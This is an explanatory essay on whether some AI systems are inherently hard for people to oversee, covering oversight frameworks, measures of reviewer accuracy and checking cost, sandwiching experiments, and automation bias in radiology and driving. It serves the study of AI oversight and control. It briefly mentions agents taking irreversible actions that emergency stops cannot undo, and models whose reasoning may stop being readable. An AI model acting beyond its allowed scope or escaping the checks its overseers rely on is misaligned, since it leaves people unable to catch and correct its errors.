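# Are some AI systems inherently hard to oversee, whatever their design?

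## What does it mean for an AI system to be inherently hard to oversee?

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does, judging whether that is right, and being able to correct or stop it. The overseer may be a person, a team or another program. Many institutions rely on oversight to catch errors that testing misses. Hospitals ask radiologists to check diagnostic software's findings, programmers approve code written by language models, and European law requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These practices assume that someone is able to oversee the system. For some systems that is doubtful, and it matters a good deal whether a better design would remove the doubt.

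In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe two systems that nobody can usefully monitor as they work. One is the low-level controller of a car's fuel injection, which acts too quickly for a person to follow, let alone intervene. The other is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, including computer code) changing a complex piece of software. A reviewer may see the changes and still be unable to tell what they will do, because very often even the software's own developers do not understand the effects of a change. The reviewer's job is even harder if the software has no active developers left.

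The controller is hard to oversee because of its speed, but engineers can describe the engine and every relevant scenario in advance and program limits that the controller cannot exceed, so nobody needs to watch it. Automatic tests and formal proofs can do something similar for code, but only to the extent that someone has specified what the code must and must not do. Manheim and Homewood offer both cases as illustrations, without measurements.

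### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs evidence of what the system is doing, enough understanding to interpret that evidence, time to think, and the power to change what happens next. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, approval becomes largely a formality when a human reviewer lacks evidence, time or authority. The code example shows why the reviewer also needs understanding.

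Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a finer breakdown in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They separate the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. They describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, which succeeds only if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer have the authority, skill and will to act, and that a suitable action be feasible at that moment.

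One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist supervising it could fail at any of the five points. The software might show no measure of its confidence, or she might miss the warning on a crowded display. She might mistake a low probability for an all-clear. She might lack permission to override the result, or her correction might arrive after the patient has gone home.

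Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer needs causal power over the system, "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two concern the overseer's state of mind. Someone who monitors a fleet of driverless cars on an uneventful shift may have perfect information and a working stop button, but still fail because no normal person could keep paying attention. Time is not a separate condition because it acts through the others. A warning with a few seconds' notice leaves too little time to learn what is happening, and an override option that lasts a fraction of a second gives the overseer no real power.

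Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave "sufficient" vague, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a tool that ranks university applications require different amounts of knowledge and power. Both frameworks are conceptual. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on theirs in four fields, and in hiring it revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The exercise did not test whether using the template helps people catch more errors.

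### Control, oversight and noticing failure

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" as the general term and divide it into control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits, isolated test environments, or requiring a person to approve an action. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give someone a reason to prevent the next one. Examples include audits of logs, appeals against automated decisions, and accident reports. This use of "oversight" is narrower than the usual one, which includes stepping in while the system runs. The distinction shows that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some form of control, because an alarm prevents nothing unless someone can then stop the machine.

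They argue that the ability to detect failures is the one indispensable condition for all oversight. They put it ahead of the ability to reverse failures, which makes sense because people can't respond to a failure they haven't noticed. A bank that notices a fraudulent payment in time can undo it. Even if the harm is permanent, a firm that notices it can prevent a repetition, and other firms can take warning. They also observe that people miss failures for two reasons. Some reviewers are tired or careless, and a second reviewer may catch what they overlooked. Others lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure, and more review of the same sort does not help.

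When there is no better measure of oversight, one suggestion is to multiply three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers look at half of a model's code changes, recognise 40 per cent of the faults in them, and repair 90 per cent of the faults they recognise, they remove 18 per cent of all faults (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9).

The fuel-injection controller is consistent with the claim about detection. Nobody detects its failures one by one, but it is safe because engineers could foresee them and write limits against them, which is a form of control. Manheim and Homewood think that designing such limits is impossible with present methods where the context changes or the range of possible actions has no bounds. Sometimes, then, neither detection nor control is possible, and they conclude that "meaningful supervision cannot always occur". Harm may arrive faster than a person can understand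 and react, or no procedure may cover the situation. They therefore want developers to argue, for each risk, that the supervision in place is sufficient, and they do not count naming a person "in the loop" as an argument. They remain hopeful about limited and well-understood systems.

Their argument is based on a review of writing about management, control theory and AI policy. The review makes a good case that supervision fails in some deployments, but it doesn't establish whether a different design would also have failed in those deployments, as it would have to if the difficulty were inherent.

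### Difficulty as a relation

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo call alignment, in the sense of an AI system trying to do what someone wants, a "two-place predicate", meaning that a system is always aligned with a particular person or body. Similarly, the difficulty of oversight depends on at least five things: the system, the task, the overseer, the resources available (time, skill and information), and the rate of missed errors that someone is prepared to tolerate. Changing any of the other four can make a hard case easy without changing the system.

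How hard a system is to oversee depends partly on who oversees it. Tallinn and Ngo note that human experts already struggle to tell blunders from brilliant moves by chess and Go programs. A stronger program judging the same moves might have no such trouble.

An overseer's limited time may become a problem sooner than her limited intelligence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. For example, an expert who needs 20 minutes to check a change properly can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If a system submits 240 changes a day, nine-tenths of them go unchecked, even if she could have understood every line.

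*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight demand as the amount of oversight a process needs, and the oversight gap as the difference between that demand and the oversight actually achieved. A company can quickly widen the gap by dismissing half its reviewers. Automation can also narrow it, since AI systems leave extensive logs and can be monitored more continuously than human employees would accept.

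How hard a system is to oversee also depends on its use. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This works as long as someone is present to notice. If the same car makes deliveries with nobody inside, an error may go unobserved. Use also affects how many errors are tolerable. A text adventure game and a pump that delivers drugs into a vein could produce equally obscure errors, but only the pump would need an overseer who catches nearly all of them.

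### The claim, stated exactly

These five terms make it possible to say what inherent difficulty is. Fix a job and a standard of performance, and let *D* be the set of all possible designs that do the job at least that well. For a design *d* in *D*, let *C*(*d*, *O*, *e*) be the effort that an overseer *O* must spend to catch all but a fraction *e* of its errors while there is still time to act. If *O* cannot reach that rate at any price, *C* is infinite. The job is inherently hard for *O* to supervise on a budget *B* if

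*C*(*d*, *O*, *e*) > *B* for every *d* in *D*.

Because the claim covers every design, a single design that does the job equally well and that the overseer can manage would refute it. Failures with existing products can't prove it, however many there are, because it also covers designs that nobody has built. Support has to come from a proof, or from some feature that any design must have to do the job.

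Speed can make a system inherently hard to oversee. A fuel injection controller is inherently hard to oversee for an unaided person who must approve each action before it happens, because a controller slow enough for that person to keep up with could not run the engine. People don't worry about this because programmed limits keep the controller safe. Inherent difficulty of oversight is separate from danger, and a system can have a lot of either without the other.

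People often confuse the claim that some AI systems are inherently hard to oversee with three others. The most common of these is that *present designs* are hard to oversee. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement, reduce the attention and skill of the people who are supposed to check them. They complain that hardly anyone asks whether effective oversight of a given system is possible. But their own position concerns current practice. They recommend interfaces that slow the user down at important moments, staff rotation, and practice that preserves skills, which makes sense only if a different arrangement would improve oversight.

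The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, takes a milder view of current systems. Its researchers interviewed 25 experts for a May 2026 report. In the summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, they judge that existing oversight techniques largely work on today's systems. They add that this success depends on properties that may not last, such as current models' tendency to reason in text that people can read, and they count more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, notes that it uses a weaker notion of oversight than research on "scalable oversight", which seeks methods robust enough to train systems more capable than people.

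Mitchell and colleagues are gloomy about oversight and the institute is relatively calm, mostly because they consider different overseers. Mitchell and colleagues write about users who approve one prompt after another, whereas the institute has in mind specialists who can read a model's reasoning and probe its internal activity. Neither position bears directly on whether some systems are inherently hard to oversee. If design choices can remove a property that helps overseers, developers can also try to preserve it.

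Another substitute claim is that *the task is hard to check*, whoever does it. A human programmer's change to an old and tangled system may be as baffling to a reviewer as a language model's. Such tasks are good candidates for inherent difficulty, but a system that does one is not necessarily inherently hard to oversee. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a system that solves a Sudoku puzzle with many possible solutions and hands over only some of its entries. The overseer is more intelligent than the system and can also solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions differ from the system's, so it cannot tell whether the entries belong to a valid grid. If the maker has the system hand over the whole grid, the system still does its job, and anyone can check the solution in a minute or two.

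The strongest substitute claim is that *no overseer* could succeed, whether expert, team or machine, on any budget. Some writers hold that controlling advanced AI is impossible in this sense. A single capable overseer would refute them, but might be of no use to a hospital or a driver who has to supervise the system now. Overseeing a system can be inherently hard for every driver even if a laboratory with a month to spare would find it easy.

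### What counts as design

The condition that the designs do the job *equally well* matters because some design choices make the job smaller. Design includes everything the maker chooses about a system: its architecture, training, interface, built-in limits and permitted conditions of use. Automatic flight guidance, for example, operates only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and infusion pumps keep to set ranges of dose and flow. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the general remedy, which is to reduce the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions until people can supervise them. Likewise, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions, and a maker can respond by building agents that cannot take them.

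Almost no system is inherently hard to oversee if its designers can always shrink its job, because some version is usually slow and narrow enough for a person to follow. On the other hand, requiring an agent to act at machine speed and never consult anybody rules out human approval whatever the design. To avoid settling the question by definition, we have to describe the job by the results people want from it, such as working software or a correct diagnosis, and then see how far a supervisable design falls short of them.

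Even then people will disagree about which results count. Tallinn and Ngo propose AI "delegates" that act only within the scope of their instructions. They accept that such a system would pass up beneficial actions no one had requested, and they call this a feature. They also expect a system that need not wait for human decisions to be faster than closely supervised competitors. A buyer who only wants instructions carried out loses nothing by using the delegate, but for a buyer who wants that speed, the delegate does the job less well. In that case, the fact that it is easier to supervise doesn't show whether the difficulty of oversight is inherent.

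The boundary of the system can shift in a similar way. Manheim and Homewood point out that a factory may describe its quality inspectors either as overseers of an automated line or as part of the line. Similarly, an automatic code checker can be counted as part of the product, in which case adding it improves the design, or as a separate program that supervises the product, in which case adding it improves the overseer. Either description works if it is used for every design being compared.

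With cars, much can depend on such decisions. Engineers call the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work its operational design domain. A driver may well find it easier to supervise a system that steers only on divided highways than one that steers anywhere. Engineers, regulators and courts may disagree about whether the restricted version is a safer design of the same product or a different product.

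## How can the difficulty of supervision be measured?

Claiming that one design is easier to supervise than another requires a measurement of each. The overseer's effort, *C*(*d*, *O*, *e*) in the definition above, is hard to measure as a whole, so researchers measure parts of it. Some fix the conditions of review and count the errors that people catch. Others compare the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, or calculate how much of a system's output a person still has to read. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts use an AI model to try to answer questions whose answers only experts know.

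### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the wrong outputs she accepts are misses. Her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she flags. We need both rates because a reviewer who flags every output has a perfect hit rate, but her flags don't help separate wrong outputs from correct ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates in a sensitivity index, *d′* (read "d-prime"):

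*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645. In the theory, each output gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from right and wrong outputs overlap. She flags any output whose impression exceeds her threshold. The index is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and an index of zero means she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones.

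Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulate an organisation whose reviewers normally have the help of an automated checker. In the simulation, reviewers detect 50 per cent of errors when the checker is out of order. If they also flag 5 per cent of correct outputs by mistake, *d′* is 0 + 1.645, or about 1.64. Given 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, they would catch 5 errors and raise about 50 false alarms, so only one flag in eleven would point to a real error.

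With the checker working, the same reviewers detect 91.1 per cent of errors. Since *z*(0.911) is about 1.35, *d′* rises to 2.99. They now catch nine of the ten errors but still raise about 50 false alarms, so five flags in six are mistaken. When errors are rare, even a very good reviewer spends most of her follow-up time on correct outputs.

Reviewers can also catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious. If the imaginary reviewers without a checker accept a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, they detect 78.9 per cent of errors instead of 50. In the example, they would catch about three more errors but raise some 150 more false alarms. Their *d′* is still 1.64 because they are no better at telling errors from correct work. This makes *d′* useful for comparing designs, since an interface that only makes reviewers more suspicious will raise their hit rate but not their *d′*.

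The formula assumes that a reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs vary by the same amount. If they don't, *d′* changes with the reviewer's threshold, and Gan and Gan recommend another index. *d′* also leaves out how long the review takes, whether anyone acts on the result, and how much each error matters, so missing a misspelt name counts the same as missing a fatal dose.

### Planting errors

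Ordinary work seldom contains enough errors for a reliable test. A reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch three or seven out of ten. Someone would also have to establish independently which of the 1,000 outputs were wrong. Researchers therefore often plant known errors in material they have otherwise verified. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases would estimate their imaginary reviewers' *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to distinguish a *d′* of 1.64 from one of 2.99 but not to detect a small decline in skill. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate.

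*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports such a test on people. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, using a scale from 1 to 5, first on their own and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted, and with 10 per cent of the scores the AI had got right. This gives a *d′* of about 1.13. If 1,000 outputs contained ten errors, reviewers of this ability would catch four and raise about a hundred false alarms.

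The experts caught larger planted errors much more often, finding 29 per cent of those that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. Dong and colleagues also left out 8 of their original 34 planted errors, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This makes the test fairer, but it removes errors that would be especially hard to supervise. One video already contained an unplanted error of that sort, in which the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation when they watched it unaided, but the AI judge noticed the mistake.

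The results of tests of automated reviewers also depend on which errors are chosen. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the language model Claude found all five textbook bugs in a set of short programs, such as a faulty leap-year rule. The researchers then planted bugs that only someone familiar with an industry's conventions would recognise, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days. A panel of four models caught these bugs between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the bug and the model. Five bugs per set are too few for precise rates, but the difference between the sets is clear. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a larger test with 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, found that almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

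In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first attempt was too easy to be a useful test of the models, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. The best of 11 automated reviewers then caught 71 errors, and all 11 together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, he had removed the disclosures about pre-registration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

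Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't calculate *d′* from his results. The best reviewer made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of them were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) addressed this problem by testing one AI checker in two ways. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many it would find, and went through 316 problems it had flagged in 60 published papers to see how many were real. The second test yields the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision is easier to obtain than a false-alarm rate because nobody can count all the things in a scientific paper that are not mistakes.

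A planted-error score measures how well a particular reviewer catches the errors that a particular researcher chose. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of his work, because no one knows how common each type of error is in real papers. The frequency of errors may matter too, because people find it harder to stay alert when only one output in a hundred is wrong. Dong and colleagues altered more than a quarter of the AI's scores.

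### The cost of checking and the cost of doing

Another way to measure the difficulty is to fix the standard of checking and record how long it takes to meet, rather than fix the conditions and count the errors. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to draft a contract and half an hour to check someone else's draft thoroughly. Software that drafts the contract in a minute saves her about two and a half hours. If a thorough check means going back to every precedent and takes three hours, the software saves her no time, and she will be tempted to check less thoroughly.

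In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop an economic theory that compares the cost of automating a task with the cost for people of verifying the result. They define the "measurability gap" as the difference between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify are safe to industrialise. Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have a reason to deploy AI without checking it because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. The other two zones contain tasks that are hard to automate, divided by whether people can verify them. The theory offers an explanation for why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short code snippets, which users can check in seconds.

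They argue that the gap is bound to widen, but this depends on their assumptions. They assume that the cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, and that the cost of verification cannot fall in the same way because human time and experience limit it. They also doubt that AI can take over the checking, since models may share blind spots and give false confidence.

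Litvak's results are mixed evidence for this. His best reviewer cost 30 cents a paper, or about four cents for each planted error it caught, which is far less than an expert's time. The models also missed partly different errors, so combining them raised the total caught from 71 to 93. But no model caught the other seven, and someone still has to decide which of the roughly 50 comments per paper identify real problems, so automated checking can replace the work of finding errors with the work of judging alarms.

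Using the gap as a measure requires estimating how much effort it takes to do a particular task and how much it takes to check the result. The estimate for checking means little unless we also know the detection rate, because a reviewer who approves everything after ten seconds spends very little effort but catches no errors.

### How much is left to inspect

A firm can check less if it knows which outputs are likely to be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measures the "review burden", the share of a system's output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors within a chosen limit. The reviewer checks outputs in order of the system's stated confidence, lowest first. Ahuja set the limit at 1 per cent of all elements, where an element might be a fee in a fund document or a match against a list of names.

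The study covered six kinds of document work in financial services, using four models and three setups. Ahuja used half of the cases to find the confidence level at which a reviewer could stop reviewing, then applied that level to the other half. A firm would do much the same if it ran a pilot and then moved on to new documents.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share to inspect | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
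| Plain: the model does the task | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| The model also cites sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| As above, and the model then checks its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

With the plain set-up, reviewers must inspect everything because they have no way to choose what to skip. Asking for sources and confidence halved the burden of review without making the models more accurate. Accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs, though people often use it as one.

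The figures of 49 and 44 per cent need some caution because they are averages that include combinations of model and task in which too many errors got through. Ahuja criticises self-checking as the only set-up that breaks the error limit, but it stayed within the limit in just one combination fewer than the set-up without it. Ahuja also calculated the burden for a reviewer who knows in advance where the errors are, as a minimum that no real reviewer could achieve. For self-checking, this minimum is 47 per cent, which is higher than the 44 per cent in the practical test. That can happen if the practical test lets through more errors than the limit allows.

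The calculation also assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she looks at, because Ahuja worked from answer keys, not from the performance of human reviewers. The plain set-up could stay within the limit every time only under this assumption. It got 3.8 per cent of elements wrong, so a reviewer who read everything but caught half the errors would leave 1.9 per cent wrong, nearly twice the limit. The review burden therefore measures how much there is to read, and a detection rate is also needed to work out how many errors the review removes.

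This is a small study by one independent researcher, and most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones. It also shows how much the scores depend on a correct answer key. Ahuja had entered the wrong answer for one case, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. The automatic checks all missed the error, and Ahuja found it only because the result looked implausible.

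### Sandwiching

For some tasks, the available overseer cannot produce an answer key, however carefully she reads. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed sandwiching in 2021 to study this situation. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. Finally, the experts grade the result to show how far the non-experts fell short.

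*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version tried at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU collection. Another five answered questions from the QuALITY collection about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

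| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Average person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Average person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Group vote with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individual participants with the model thus closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model and the experts. The researchers called this encouraging but did not think chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems. The averages for people are based on four participants per task, because the researchers excluded one from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which real overseers of unfamiliar work do not. Access to the model raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54 to 80 per cent.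 When the group vote had the highest possible confidence rating, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that the participants had succeeded partly by answering themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. In the original data on exam questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which fits that explanation. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything the overseer knows.

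They therefore ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which most participants knew little about. The model answered exactly three-quarters of the questions correctly. In the first study, 192 people raised their accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent by talking to the model, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting its answer every time. In the second, 106 people answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They scored 73 or 74 per cent, depending on whether they also received research tips from the model.

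Sandwiching results are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison with plain deference, and separating hits from false alarms makes them clearer. In the first study, each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model initially answered wrongly, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18 per cent of the model's correct answers, which gives a *d′* of roughly 0.6. This figure may overstate how well participants spotted errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Researchers can repeat the experiment with stronger models to see how overseers fare as the gap in ability grows.

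A more recent experiment applies sandwiching to work without a single correct answer. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had models turn a vague request for a website into a requirements document, then counted how many of the user's hidden wishes the document met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, free conversation with the user satisfied 36 per cent of the wishes, and breaking the job into a series of small choices for the user raised this to 55 per cent. However, a standard coding tool that asked the user nothing reached 46 per cent, so the gain from supervision is smaller than the comparison with free conversation suggests. Most of the tests also used one language model to play the user and another to grade the documents, so they are weak evidence about people.

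Sandwiching experiments need someone who can eventually tell whether the non-experts were right. This limits them to tasks that some expert has already mastered, although overseers may need help most with tasks beyond any expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for tasks that span several specialities. Experts who cannot name the correct answer may still be able to rule out some wrong ones, and the paper shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements. There is also little evidence from real workplaces. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no one has documented a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

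### From one design to every design

All four measures apply only to designs that somebody has built and tested, so none of them can show by itself that a difficulty is inherent. Bowman and colleagues compared people with and without a single model, so their results don't show how people would have done with a model built to be easier to question. Ahuja compared only three designs. If the study had tested only the plain set-up, the review burden of 100 per cent might have seemed inherent to document work in finance. Asking the same models for sources and a statement of confidence halved that burden, and a set-up that nobody has tried might reduce it further.

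## Why do people miss the errors of a machine that is usually right?

An overseer can miss an error that she would recognise at once if someone pointed it out. She may have stopped watching, looked only where the machine directed her, or trusted its answer over her own judgement. Psychologists and engineers have studied such failures for over seventy years, often in factories, cockpits and cars. A maker or employer could prevent these failures without changing the AI system if they come from how people organise the monitoring. But if they come from fixed limits of human attention, they will affect any design that relies on a person to watch.

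### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic argument that automation leaves people the part of the job they do worst. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate every task they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

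An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal, but she has been watching instead of practising. She may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target, and then she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own actions are causing the swings. She also has no clear sense of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, and an emergency leaves no time for that.

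Bainbridge, citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This decline in noticing rare events is called the vigilance decrement. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

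Bainbridge's last point, that the operator has "an impossible task", concerns judgement more than attention. A plant installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator cannot check such decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant automated them because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

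The paper combines earlier studies of operators with reasoning about their jobs, and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its claims have stronger evidence than others.

### Why reliability makes the watcher worse

A person watching a machine can become less alert because she is tired, which rest can fix, or because she has learned that the machine is usually right. Researchers call the second problem complacency. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the example of a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If the car stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every sign, but hardly anyone will be ready when it stops at 999 in a row and then drives through the next one.

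The driver reasonably expects the next stop to go well. A standard rule estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2), so after 999 correct stops, the estimated chance of a failure is about one in a thousand. But if the car does fail to stop and she is unprepared, she could die.

We can use signal detection theory to estimate how many errors such trust makes reviewers miss. In Gan and Gan's simulation, reviewers without the automated checker caught half of all errors. Suppose they also flagged 5 per cent of correct outputs, and that growing trust lowered this to 1 per cent. They would then catch only a quarter of the errors, even if their ability to tell right from wrong stayed the same.

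Rare errors also give people little practice at spotting them. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day sees an error about every two working days if the system is wrong once in 100 outputs, but only about every five months if it is wrong once in 5,000. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

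*Shared control versus traded control in driving*, a survey of research on automation by de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), cites some experimental support for this. In a driving experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, participants braked later when the automation had been 100 per cent reliable than when it had been 50 per cent reliable or when they drove by hand. The survey suggests that people waited because they assumed the car would deal with the problem. Because the experiment compared perfect automation with automation that fails half the time, it gives little evidence about the range that matters most in practice, such as the difference between one failure in 100 and one in 10,000.

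How often real problems occur can affect a reviewer's judgment even when the machine makes no mistake. In breast screening, AI can sort examinations by the expected likelihood of cancer, so that some radiologists read a pile with far more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that this could shift a radiologist's threshold without her noticing.

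### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. De Winter and colleagues, citing a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, describe it as relying on automation to save mental effort. It can lead people to follow bad advice despite signs that it is wrong (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). In a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system, operators who made more errors of commission were less likely to check the raw sensor data.

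Radiologists have taken part in some of the clearest experiments. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen its suggestions. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

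| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers were right less than half the time. Without any suggestions, these radiologists might have scored lower than the first column shows, so the table probably exaggerates how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. They didn't miss the errors because errors were very rare, since three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong. The radiologists apparently needed only ten good suggestions to find the system credible.

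*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In cases where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the result suggests that some experts can resist some wrong suggestions.

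A false alarm gives the reader something to examine, but when the AI overlooks a cancer, she must find it without help in a place the machine has treated as normal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press article on a newer study in the journal *Radiology*, reports that such omissions reduced the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated less often on these cases and spent less time looking at them. This suggests that they collected less evidence and so had less chance of becoming suspicious, which is a different mechanism from a higher threshold for raising the alarm.

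Anchoring is a related bias, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first answer she sees. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. An anchored reader may study the whole image carefully and still interpret it in light of the machine's answer. Making her spend longer on it wouldn't necessarily help, but showing her the machine's answer only after she has formed her own might.

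### Drivers who supervise

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and must step in whenever necessary, possibly without warning. At Level 3, the driver may do other things but must take over when the car asks. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by human–automation interaction researchers, describes the Level 2 driver's job as "leftover allocation", much as Bainbridge described the operator's. It rejects the manufacturers' usual response to fatal crashes, that the driver should have paid attention.

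A driver who only watches may lose situation awareness, which means seeing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an alert driver sees that a parked car's front wheels have turned, realises that it may pull out, and prepares to brake. A driver who only watches may also lose track of what the automation is doing. A car might combine lane keeping, emergency braking and traffic light detection, and drivers have trouble telling which are active.

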